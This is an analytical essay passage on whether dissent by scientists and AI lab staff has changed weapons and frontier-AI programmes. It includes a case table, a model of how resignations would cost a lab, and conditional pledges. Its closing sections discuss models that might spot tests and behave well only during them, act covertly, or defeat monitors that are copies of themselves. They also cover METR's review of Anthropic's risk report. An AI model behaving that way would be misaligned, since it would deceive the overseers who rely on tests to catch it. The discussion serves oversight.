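This objection is serious because reinforcement learning was among the dissenters' greatest worries. Coxon had asked his fellow researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent reinforcement learning run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". A badly chosen limit could encourage such a run.

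Limiting computing power would have problems too. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders assumed. A workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, including tests of what a model can do, and the labs could disagree about each one.

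Pachocki and Kaplan had signed the July letter, and by December they were trying to design one of the tools it had asked the government to help develop. This was close to what Schulman had hoped for when he signed. But they had not yet agreed on a measure, which their companies needed before they could set a shared limit.

The grade for the calls to slow down is "changed terms". Outside evaluators now work inside both companies under conditions that neither had accepted a year earlier, but the companies continue to train and release stronger models. The staff helped bring about this change, though the summer's intrusions probably contributed more. Coxon mainly made the response faster and more public. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, when OpenAI will have to decide whether to let the evaluators stay.

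## What decided whether dissent worked

In 18 cases from 1944 to 2026, dissent by scientists, engineers or their companies never stopped a programme outright. It helped to cut two missile-defence programmes, and it led some companies to give up work that their customers could get elsewhere. The words in brackets in the table show how much the dissenters contributed to each outcome. Some outcomes, such as the cuts to the Army's HoloLens headsets, had nothing to do with the protest.

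| Case | Who dissented, and how | What they wanted | Were they replaceable? | Outside ally | Grade (share of credit) | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1944 | Joseph Rotblat; private resignation | To leave the project | Yes | None | No change | – |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Chicago scientists; secret report | A demonstration of the bomb first | Yes, as advisers | None | No change on the bomb's use | – |
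| ABM, 1968–72 | Physicists, programmers, residents; public argument | No deployment | Yes | About half the Senate | Programme cut or delayed (large) | Until 2002 |
| SDI software, 1985 | David Parnas; protest resignation, feasibility critique | An end to reliance on untrustworthy software | Yes | Congress's technical advisers | Changed terms (modest) | Yes, after five years |
| SDI funds, 1985–93 | Nearly 7,000 academics; boycott | Cancellation | Yes | About half the Senate | Programme cut or delayed (small) | Little over five years |
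| Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google staff; letter, a few refusals and resignations | No warfare technology | The 4,000, no; Google, yes | None | One participant withdrew (most) | Until 2025 |
| KAIST, 2018 | Over 50 foreign researchers; boycott | No weapons without human control | No | None | Changed terms, marginally (most) | No known breach |
| Rekognition, 2018–20 | 450 Amazon staff; letter | No sales to police | Yes | IBM, which left the business first | One participant withdrew (little) | Extended indefinitely in 2021 |
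| HoloLens, 2019 | Over 250 Microsoft staff; letter | Cancellation | Yes | None | Programme cut or delayed (none) | – |
| Nimbus, 2021–24 | Google and Amazon staff; letters, sit-ins | Cancellation | Yes | None | No change | – |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | 747 of 770 staff; threat to leave | Sam Altman's return | No | Microsoft, which offered jobs | No change to the work | Altman still in charge |
| OpenAI's priorities, 2024 | Jan Leike; protest resignation | More attention to safety | Yes | None | No change | – |
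| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo; refusal to sign | Freedom to criticise | Yes | None | Changed terms at most (most, with a reporter) | No known reversal |
| Unit 8200, 2024–25 | A small Microsoft group; vigil, disruptions, sit-ins | No Israeli military sales | Yes | None | One participant withdrew (small) | Yes, in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | The company; refusal | Two limits on use | Not at first | One court for, one against | One participant withdrew (most) | So far |
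| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Staff and outsiders; public criticism, one resignation | Stricter limits | Yes | None | Changed terms (part) | So far |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Reportedly over 600 staff; letter | No classified work | Yes | None | No change | – |
| Calls to slow down, 2026 | Over 1,300 lab staff; statement, one resignation | Means of pacing AI | Individually, yes | A few senators | Changed terms (part) | So far |

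### Scarce labour and near-unanimity

How hard dissenters were to replace does not fully explain how much they won. It fits the case of OpenAI, which could not have run without its staff in 2023. But in the ABM dispute, the Pentagon always had enough physicists and programmers for Safeguard, and Safeguard's opponents still helped bring about the deepest cut in the table.

Anthropic is an awkward case too, because in February 2026 it was about as hard to replace as a supplier can be, yet the Pentagon did not accept its terms and signed up its competitors within months. Scarcity gives dissenters power only until the buyer finds a substitute, and a refusal gives the buyer a strong reason to look for one.

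Near-unanimity is also consistent with what happened at OpenAI, but dissent has worked with much less support. Google gave up Maven after only about 5% of its staff had signed a letter, and Kokotajlo was one person. Wide support was not always enough either. Most of the faculty in the top American physics departments promised to refuse SDI money, but this had little effect because contractors and government laboratories did most of the work.

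Unanimity can also be a result of success, because people are more willing to sign a threat once it looks safe and likely to work. Some of OpenAI's staff may have signed for this reason after Microsoft offered them jobs.

### The size of the demand

A narrow demand that an employer can grant by itself should be easier to win, but the employer can still refuse. KAIST's president needed no one else's approval to promise not to develop autonomous weapons, and he made the promise within hours. Microsoft could also have cancelled its HoloLens contract, but it refused.

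Google had less freedom over Nimbus than its staff may have assumed, so the case is not the clear counterexample it appears to be. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract prevents Google and Amazon from denying service to particular Israeli government bodies or halting it because of a boycott. Google could not have given the protesters what they wanted without breaking its contract. A customer who worries about staff revolts can thus negotiate terms in advance that bar managers from giving in to them.

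How much an institution would lose by conceding seems to matter more than how narrow the concession is. KAIST may have lost nothing by making its promise, and OpenAI lost little by dropping its threat to former employees' shares. Cancelling HoloLens would have cost Microsoft $479 million. Maven is the main exception, because Google gave up a contract that it reportedly hoped would grow to $250 million. Dissenters improve their chances by demanding something an institution can easily give up, but winning it may change very little.

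### Technical credibility and outside help

Technical credibility helped Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin in the ABM debate, but it didn't help James Franck's committee, which faced equally eminent scientists and could not argue in public. The Maven protesters succeeded without arguing that the software would fail. Credibility probably matters most when dissenters have to persuade people who, unlike an employer that built the technology, can't judge the engineering themselves.

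The last possible factor is an outside body that can act on the dissenters' arguments by voting or making rules. The ABM case fits best, because senators used the scientists' arguments against Safeguard, and a treaty later set binding limits on ABM systems. Maven again doesn't fit, since no legislature or court made Google leave the project.

All three programmes that shrank depended on money from Congress. That supports the explanation, but the HoloLens case shows that legislators can have their own reasons for doing what dissenters want.

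Outside bodies can also decline to help dissenters. In 2026, a federal judge sided with Anthropic over one Pentagon designation of the company as a supply chain risk, but an appeals court upheld the other. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The control over Claude that had allowed Anthropic to refuse became an argument against trusting the company.

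The calls to slow down AI met a divided Congress. A week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Still, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But the main concession that autumn came from the companies, which let in outside evaluators.

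### Changing a company or a programme

Some of these contradictions disappear if changing one company's conduct is treated separately from changing a whole programme. A company's managers care about recruitment, morale and reputation, and they can settle a dispute in one meeting, so staff can win quickly, as they did over Maven. But the programme's sponsor keeps its money and can spend it elsewhere. In all four cases graded "one participant withdrew", the customer had another supplier or could expect to find one.

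To change a whole programme, dissenters had to affect its budget or its legal basis, which was much slower. The ABM's opponents spent four years on this and lost every major Senate vote in that time. But a limit on the programme applied to every supplier at once. When a Senate committee refused money for four Safeguard sites in 1970, the Army could not get around the decision by hiring a different contractor.

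Reis argues that pressure from AI workers should complement regulation, because states often want powerful technology companies to strengthen them against other states and so have an incentive to leave those companies alone. This concern is reasonable, and Congress's inaction in 2026 is consistent with it. But the cases show that worker pressure by itself is limited too, because it usually affected only the workers' own employer.

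The form of a concession affected how long it lasted. The limits in the ABM Treaty survived for 30 years, while Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven and Congress's restraint on SDI spending lasted little more than five. An annual budget expires, so opponents have to win the argument again every year. A treaty stays in force until a government acts to leave it, which may harm its relations with other countries. A company's policy also continues by default, but its managers can quickly drop it.

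### Belfield's explanation

In 2020, when the Maven victory was still recent, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk attributed the AI community's early successes to a shared culture and strong bargaining power.

For the shared culture, he used the idea of an *epistemic community*, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and what policy should achieve. An earlier example is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped to shape the ABM Treaty. Research on such groups suggests that they have most influence under five conditions:

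- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- Respected data exist, and the experts' goals are compatible with those of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early, or while the questions are still technical.
- They are more credible and united than their opponents.

Belfield thought AI researchers largely met these conditions. They attended the same few conferences and had already organised a boycott of a closed-access journal.

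Bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree, and on how well it can bear its own losses. AI companies needed highly skilled people who were hard to find. Estimates of the number available ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Online services also need constant maintenance, so a company cannot stockpile them before a strike. The lack of unions and the widespread use of non-disclosure agreements weakened the employees' position.

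Belfield expected most of these conditions to continue, but he warned that the AI community's window of influence "may be shrinking". More students were training in AI, and it was unclear whether demand for them would grow as fast. The community might also become less united as it grew.

Belfield was right to worry about unity, at least on military work. He had suggested that people who favoured working with the armed forces might prove more united than those who didn't. A much smaller share of Google's workforce signed letters in 2026 than in 2018, and by 2026 even Anthropic wanted to keep its Pentagon contract and objected to only two uses. But the shared culture had not disappeared. More than a thousand employees of competing labs, including several chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though they agreed only to make a request of the government, not to refuse any work.

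The evidence on bargaining power is more mixed. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 44 American technology organisers, found that unstable and fragmented work weakened workers' bargaining power and made them harder to organise. Large job cuts in 2023 must have made this worse. But the organisers came from many kinds of technology job, so their experience doesn't show that leading AI researchers had become easy to replace. OpenAI's staff had enormous bargaining power when they threatened to quit in November 2023. Nobody has since organised a comparable threat over safety or military work, so while bargaining power can explain why such a threat would succeed, it doesn't explain why these threats are so rare.

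Belfield argues that consumer companies are more exposed to protest, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI renegotiated its Pentagon contract while customers were leaving, which fits the argument. Google depends on the public just as much, yet it ignored its staff a few weeks later.

His explanation gives too little weight to how quickly employers could adapt. In an appendix, he described military AI as a game with three players (employees, managers and the government), each of whom could block a change. He thought managers and officials had been unprepared in 2018 because they believed they were the only two players. By 2024 they no longer believed this, as the quick dismissals at Google and Microsoft showed. The three-player game also treats employees as a single group, although the Pentagon needed only one capable company whose staff would do the work.

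Protest over military AI does not represent all activism by technology workers. Anway, in *Tech worker activism presents opportunities for building worker power*, cites a count of nearly 70 workplace actions in 2021, up from one in 2012. In "Unlikely Organizers", J. S. Tan, Natalia Luka and Emily Mazo examine why American technology workers, long considered unlikely to join labour movements, have increasingly organised. According to MIT DUSP's *JS Tan ILR Review Article*, the article also examines what this organising reveals about changing power in the industry. Labour organising can grow while protest over military customers declines, because workers whose jobs have become less secure have more reason to organise over pay and dismissals, and more to lose by objecting to a contract.

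### A study of 43 disputes

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in a wider range of cases. They searched a database of AI incidents, two earlier academic studies and news reports, and found 87 candidate disputes. They kept the 43 in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The three disagreed on 12 cases, which they settled by gathering more evidence.

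The study sorts outcomes into four levels, and one dispute can reach several:

1. **Individual.** The people harmed get compensation or other relief.
2. **System.** The organisation repairs or abandons the AI system.
3. **Structural.** Laws, policies or an organisation's general practices change.
4. **Minimal or unresolved.** The response is symbolic, or the dispute continues.

The study coded 16 of the 43 disputes as leading to some kind of abandonment, a much better record than the 18 cases in the table. One reason is that "abandonment" can mean that a single organisation withdrew, as Google did from Maven.

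A more important reason is that most of the disputes were about systems already harming people who could show the harm. In 2020, an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British students' A-level grades. The government abandoned it within days and used teachers' assessments instead. The harm was obvious, everyone knew who was responsible, and an alternative was available. Pi and colleagues found that disputes with these features could end within the year.

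The study's counterexamples include Nimbus and the 2023 "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter, which asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands signed, but no pause followed. According to the study, this was because the harms were still in the future and the demands threatened the organisations' central interests. It suggests that such campaigns may do better if they first collect evidence and win procedural safeguards.

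This fits the Unit 8200 case, in which Microsoft acted only after reporters had published detailed evidence. Sentinel fits less well, because its opponents were also warning about future harm. But the Chicago physicists had made the danger concrete by handing out maps of the area that an accidental explosion would destroy. Apparently, a future harm can move people if they can see that it would affect the place where they live.

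Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the disputes: clear harm and responsibility, coalitions and publicity, what the organisation stood to lose and what alternatives it had, enforcement, and how campaigners framed the problem. They argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. The SDI boycott supports this, since thousands of signatures did not make up for the signers' lack of leverage. The study also finds that enforcement becomes decisive after a formal victory. Enforcement was the weak point of both KAIST's promise and Google's AI Principles.

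These findings are plausible, but the study drew most of its factors from the same cases they are supposed to explain. A proper test would use new disputes. The sample also has limited relevance to dissent by researchers. Only two of the 43 disputes, Maven and Nimbus, were protests by employees over their company's government contracts, and the study excluded scholarly critiques that made no direct demand. That rule would probably have excluded Garwin and Bethe's article on the ABM.

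### What the cases leave out

Eighteen cases in 82 years is a very small sample, given that one count found nearly 70 workplace actions in 2021 alone. The 18 are also unusually famous. Journalists and historians prefer to cover disputes with well-known people, large contracts or dramatic endings. Pi and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own public sources.

It is unclear whether this bias makes dissent look more or less effective than it is. The public record omits letters that managers ignored and newspapers never mentioned, which makes dissent look more effective. But it also omits cases where a manager quietly drops a project after two engineers object, which has the opposite effect. The Google engineers who refused to build a security feature in 2018 became known only because people talked to Bloomberg.

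The cases also influenced one another. Google's managers learned from Maven, as did the companies that wanted to replace Google, so a tactic's success in 2018 may have contributed to its failure in 2024.

The explanations are also hard to separate. OpenAI's staff were hard to replace, nearly unanimous and backed by Microsoft, and they wanted something the board could grant with one vote. Any of these might have been essential. Even if each of the five explanations either applied to a case or didn't, there would be 32 possible combinations, more than the number of cases.

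Comparing similar disputes, such as those at Microsoft and Google over the war in Gaza, is more informative, but the two companies still differed in their contracts with Israel and in what reporters had published about them.

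## What refusal could do about frontier AI

More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, but none promised to stop work. If some of them quit, the harm to their employer would depend on how many left, how productive they were, how soon it could replace them and where they went next.

### What a hundred resignations would cost

As an illustration, suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 researchers resign on the same day and the lab needs six months to replace them. If those who leave are about as productive as their colleagues, the lab loses a tenth of its research work for half a year, which is 5% of a year's work, or about 2.6 weeks.

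The researchers who leave may be unusually productive. If each of the 900 who stay produces one unit of work a year, and each of the 100 who leave would have produced three, the lab loses 300 of 1,200 units, or a quarter of its annual output. If the loss lasts half a year, the lab loses 12.5% of a year's work, or about 6.5 weeks.

AI may be able to do some of the missing work. If it can do half, both losses halve, to about 1.3 and 3.3 weeks. In general, suppose that a fraction *f* of the researchers leave, each *p* times as productive as a colleague who stays. If the lab takes *t* years to replace them and AI does a share *a* of their work in the meantime, the fraction of a year's work it loses is:

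*t* × (1 − *a*) × *fp* / (1 − *f* + *fp*)

The formula wrongly treats research as the sum of what each person does. If only three people understand part of the training software, their departure could hold up everyone else. But managers can also delay minor projects and move their staff to the next big model. Replacing 100 people would take longer if several labs were recruiting from the same small pool at once.

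Even so, the losses are modest. The delay from 100 average resignations is only slightly longer than OpenAI's voluntary two-week halt in training its latest models in August 2026.

A resignation slows the field only if the person stops doing that kind of work. If the leavers join a rival, their old lab still loses its 2.6 or 6.5 weeks, but the rival gains their work, so the field as a whole may lose nothing. Researchers change labs often. In January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that several key employees of Thinking Machines had gone back to OpenAI within a week.

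### How fast automation erodes leverage

AI could do a growing share of the work of researchers who leave, though nobody has measured that share directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

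Putting 46% into the formula would be a mistake, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over and presumably kept many that they expected the agents to fail. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. The agents' performance also varied widely by task. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

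Anthropic has a more suitable measure, which weights tasks by how long they would take a person. The Rundown AI reported that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. If remaining staff could supervise Claude doing that share of the leavers' work, the imaginary lab would lose 1.9 weeks instead of 2.6, or 4.8 instead of 6.5. Those figures suggest that automation has weakened the threat to resign but is far from removing it.

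For a while, automation may make some researchers harder to replace. OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, so a researcher who leaves also stops directing several agents. A colleague can take them over, but the staff OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. When experiments are easy to run and good ideas are scarce, a lab loses more when someone with good ideas leaves.

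This advantage may be brief. The same staff said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas. OpenAI wants an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the think tank FAI in February 2026, forecast that each frontier lab's effective workforce would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI.

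One researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN in September that "you'll be able to replace many of the staff with models", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Others told CNN that they felt urgency partly because they might lose their leverage. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described a similar worry in August, though the researchers it covered were also thinking about their pay.

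Staff have the most bargaining power now, but the evidence that would persuade their colleagues to use it may arrive only when models are more dangerous and the lab may need staff much less. Staff may not know how much bargaining power they have left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that the abilities that matter for automated research were getting harder to measure.

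Automation weakens public dissent less than it weakens refusal, because the influence of someone like Jacob Coxon never depended on being hard to replace. But a lab whose AI agents do most of the research will have fewer human witnesses, and managers can choose those people more carefully.

### Conditional pledges

If one average researcher resigns from the imaginary lab, the lab loses about an hour of working time, while the researcher loses a salary and possibly a fortune in shares. Many people who would gladly stop alongside 300 colleagues therefore have little reason to stop alone.

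A conditional pledge is a promise that binds its signers only once enough people have signed. Suppose researchers at a lab promise to stop work on automated AI research if at least 300 of the lab's 1,000 researchers sign by 1 March. A law firm checks that the signers work there and keeps their names secret. If 300 sign in time, the firm publishes the list and they all stop. Otherwise, it destroys the list and nobody has to stop.

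A conditional pledge addresses the fear of making a sacrifice for nothing, and partly the fear of dismissal, because a company can fire 12 people much more easily than 300. By the formula, losing 300 average researchers for six months would set the lab back nearly eight weeks, and the lab would probably need longer than six months to replace so many. According to the theory of critical mass, which Reis cites, collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to get going. A conditional pledge lets people find out whether they have reached that number before they take much of a risk.

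A pledge could also cover several labs. Staff at Anthropic might promise to stop only if enough people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did too. Many signers of the July statement accepted the argument that a lab that slows down alone merely lets its competitors get ahead, and a joint pledge would answer it.

The 2023 threat by OpenAI's staff was conditional in a different way, because it depended on what the board did. Organisers could combine both conditions by asking signers to promise to stop work unless the company accepted an outside safety review, with the promise taking effect only once 300 people had signed.

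None of the 18 cases from 1944 to 2026 used a pledge like this, so any estimate of its effect is a guess. The obvious weakness is that signers could back out after the pledge reaches its threshold. No court is likely to enforce it, and each signer may hope that the other 299 will be enough. Managers could also offer the most important signers more money. The organisers must choose the number well, since 50 people might be too few to worry the company and 800 might never sign. If someone leaked an incomplete list, the people on it would face the danger that the pledge was supposed to spare them.

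### Unions and refusing particular tasks

The union strike ballot is a long-established form of conditional pledge, since members stop work only if enough of them vote for it. Unions also give staff an alternative to organising afresh for every dispute. In 2018, as Belfield recounts, Google employees wrote an open letter against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two of them warned that fighting each new project separately was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end Google's practice of forcing full-time staff into private arbitration. Highly paid technology workers will evidently strike in large numbers, at least for a day and over how their company treats them.

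Unions at AI companies may be reluctant to strike over how fast their company develops AI, because a union represents everyone in the workplace, including people who think the risks are exaggerated or who want their shares to rise. A union at OpenAI in 2023 would probably have sided with Sam Altman against the board, as nearly all the staff did.

A researcher can also refuse one task without quitting, as the Google engineers did when they refused to build the air gap. The researcher keeps their salary and access to information, and the refusal can concentrate pressure on a step the lab needs. But the manager can give the task to a colleague or, increasingly, to an agent. OpenAI's figures suggest that an engineer who refused to monitor training runs would be easy to replace, while one who refused to write complex inference code would be harder to replace.

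Refusal may work best where the company's own rules require a named person's approval, for example before its staff begin using a new model. A safety lead who won't approve a risk assessment withholds very little labour, but managers must then either fix the problem or openly overrule the refusal. Whistleblower laws generally would not protect the safety lead from dismissal, so this kind of refusal works best for people whose departure would embarrass the company.

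### Equity, secrecy and foreign rivals

Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September about being willing to "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, and expected many colleagues to do the same. Some probably would, but far more people have said they would quit over dangerous AI than have quit. Axios reported that other researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public, and that Dario Amodei was concerned about recruits who cared more about the money than the mission.

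Equity can discourage dissent or make it easier. Shares not yet earned give an employee a reason to stay and keep quiet, but an employee who has already sold some can afford to leave. Organisers of a pledge could also raise a fund to support signers who lost their income, so that people who are not rich could sign too.

Secrecy makes it hard for people to agree on when to stop. A researcher at one lab usually can't tell whether another has built something dangerous, so a pledge to stop at a particular capability works only if someone announces that a lab has reached it. Google DeepMind researchers have asked to be released from their non-disclosure agreements so they can discuss AI's risks publicly, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The embedded evaluators could make that announcement if their contracts allowed it.

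Staff also disagree about how to respond to the danger. Wright (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that some researchers still believed people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became. A pledge to stop training would attract only colleagues who already wanted it stopped.

Foreign rivals are the hardest obstacle, because few American or British researchers can organise their counterparts in China. How much this matters depends on the length of the delay. A lab four months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor would still be ahead after losing 6.5 weeks, but not after a year-long halt. Refusal by Western staff could therefore allow a short period of safety work without giving up the lead, but a long halt would need an agreement between governments. Coxon disagreed with Anthropic's leaders specifically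 over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate one.

### Whether worried people should stay

Many researchers who fear what their lab is building stay because they think things would be worse if they left. If the most cautious tenth of the staff resign, the people left are less cautious on average, and the company may hire replacements who worry even less. The effect could be especially large in safety research. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), an opinion column, roughly estimates that AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, the company dissolved his team the same week.

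The argument applies to an individual the reasoning that Coxon attributed to Anthropic, that nobody else would be as responsible. Its strength depends on the job. If a safety researcher leaves, their work may go undone. A pretraining researcher mostly makes models more capable and may have few chances to make them safer, so a less cautious replacement would probably produce much the same model.

The value of refusal also depends on how hard the safety problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers Anthropic great if the problems are difficult but its approaches can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. A researcher who expects the approaches to work has a good reason to stay and do the work well, but one who expects them to fail may only help the lab reach the dangerous stage sooner by staying.

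Some replies question how much influence researchers gain by staying. A respected safety team helps a lab attract recruits and reassure politicians, even if managers ignore its advice. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars funding similarly worried that accepting it would lend their universities' names to the program. Managers also have less reason to listen to critics who will never leave. Researchers usually benefit financially from staying, which doesn't make the argument for staying wrong but is a reason for them to distrust their own judgement of it.

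As a precaution, a researcher can decide in advance what would justify leaving, and tell someone. They might resolve to leave if the lab breaks one of its own safety limits or punishes a colleague for speaking honestly to an evaluator. Without such a condition, each new model can seem only a small step beyond the last, and there is never an obvious moment to resign.

Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet", because there were not enough researchers to go around. Leaving will put less pressure on labs if AI ends that shortage. But safety researchers who leave a lab may keep some access to its models by joining an evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research, which now examine models from inside the companies. They can continue much the same work there without helping to build the next model, though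 the lab may control what the evaluator can publish.

People who do safety work, have some authority and would be prepared to leave publicly therefore have a good case for staying, but someone whose job is to make models more powerful and who never objects has a weak one.

### Testing a system that could defeat its overseers

Dissenters can also argue, without resigning, that a project cannot do what it promises. David Parnas argued that nobody could trust the software for the Star Wars missile defense system because nobody could test it under real conditions before the war it was meant for. Critics can make a similar argument against claims that a very capable AI system is safe.

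Developers most need to test how a model behaves when it could do enormous harm and nobody could stop it. They can't create that situation without taking the risk they want to measure, so they have to imitate it, and a model that recognises the imitation might behave well only during the test. In the limitations section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that they might be better at acting covertly than it thought.

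The Eastport Study Group's plan to test the Star Wars defence in parts required the parts to fail independently. That requirement is harder to meet with AI, because thousands of copies of one model have identical weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A situation that makes one copy misbehave may make all of them misbehave at once, including any copies that the lab is using as monitors.

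John McCarthy's best reply to Parnas, that even an imperfect missile defence could deter an attack, doesn't apply to AI either. Uncertainty about whether an AI system will obey its developers doesn't deter anyone from doing harm, and if the system fails, that failure may itself be the disaster.

However, the comparison with Star Wars is poor for most present uses of AI. A lab can run a model millions of times, release it to a few customers, restrict what it can access, monitor it for problems and withdraw it if necessary. Congress's technical advisers counted long and heavy use among the traits of dependable systems, and popular AI models get plenty of it. Building confidence this way is sensible where people can undo mistakes, as they usually can with a coding assistant.

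The Pentagon could not test the system Parnas criticised against a real Soviet attack, but an AI lab can deliberately train a model to misbehave and then see whether its auditors notice. Anthropic cited its experience with adversarial training of this general kind as part of its evidence that its models had no severe hidden misalignment.

Staged release still leaves two gaps. It does not address risks inside the lab before release, and Anthropic's report treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. Each stage is also informative about the next only if the two are similar. They are similar when the next stage adds a tenth more customers, but a model's good behaviour with customers is weak evidence of how it would behave if put in charge of training its successor.

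The feasibility critique is therefore strongest against the claim that a system able to defeat its overseers would not try to. It is much less effective against the claim that a weaker system could not succeed if it tried, because developers can test a model's abilities much more directly than its intentions.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR made a similar distinction in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

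In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the overall risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

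METR's reviewers said that Anthropic's evidence could not establish with confidence that its models weren't misaligned, but they did not claim that the models were. Parnas had similarly separated whether the Star Wars software would work from whether anyone could justifiably believe that it would. The reviewers' criticism was narrower than his because it concerned one company's methods at one time, and the company could answer it with better methods.

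An argument that relies on models being weak becomes less convincing as they improve. About two weeks after the review, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace. Unless the evidence about alignment improves too, Anthropic will eventually have to defend its models without the argument METR found most convincing.

METR called its review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, before METR staff received employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, a power the Pentagon did not have over Parnas's essays. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's review. That is to Anthropic's credit, but readers would be safer if evaluators did not need permission to publish unfavorable findings.

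Critiques like METR's could help staff who want to refuse. Researchers who disagree about the odds of extinction may still agree that a test does not support their company's conclusion. They could refuse to approve a more capable model until the test supports that conclusion, which is easier to justify to colleagues than a demand to stop all AI development. Their argument is also just as strong if the lab no longer needs their labour.

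A feasibility critique still needs an audience that can act on it. The SDI office answered Parnas by promising that research would find better methods, and an AI company can say the same while it trains its next model. Congress could cut SDI's budget, but it does not fund most of the development of Claude or ChatGPT. The limits that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would give feasibility critiques a formal role, because a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The labs would also have to let someone else decide whether those safeguards were adequate.
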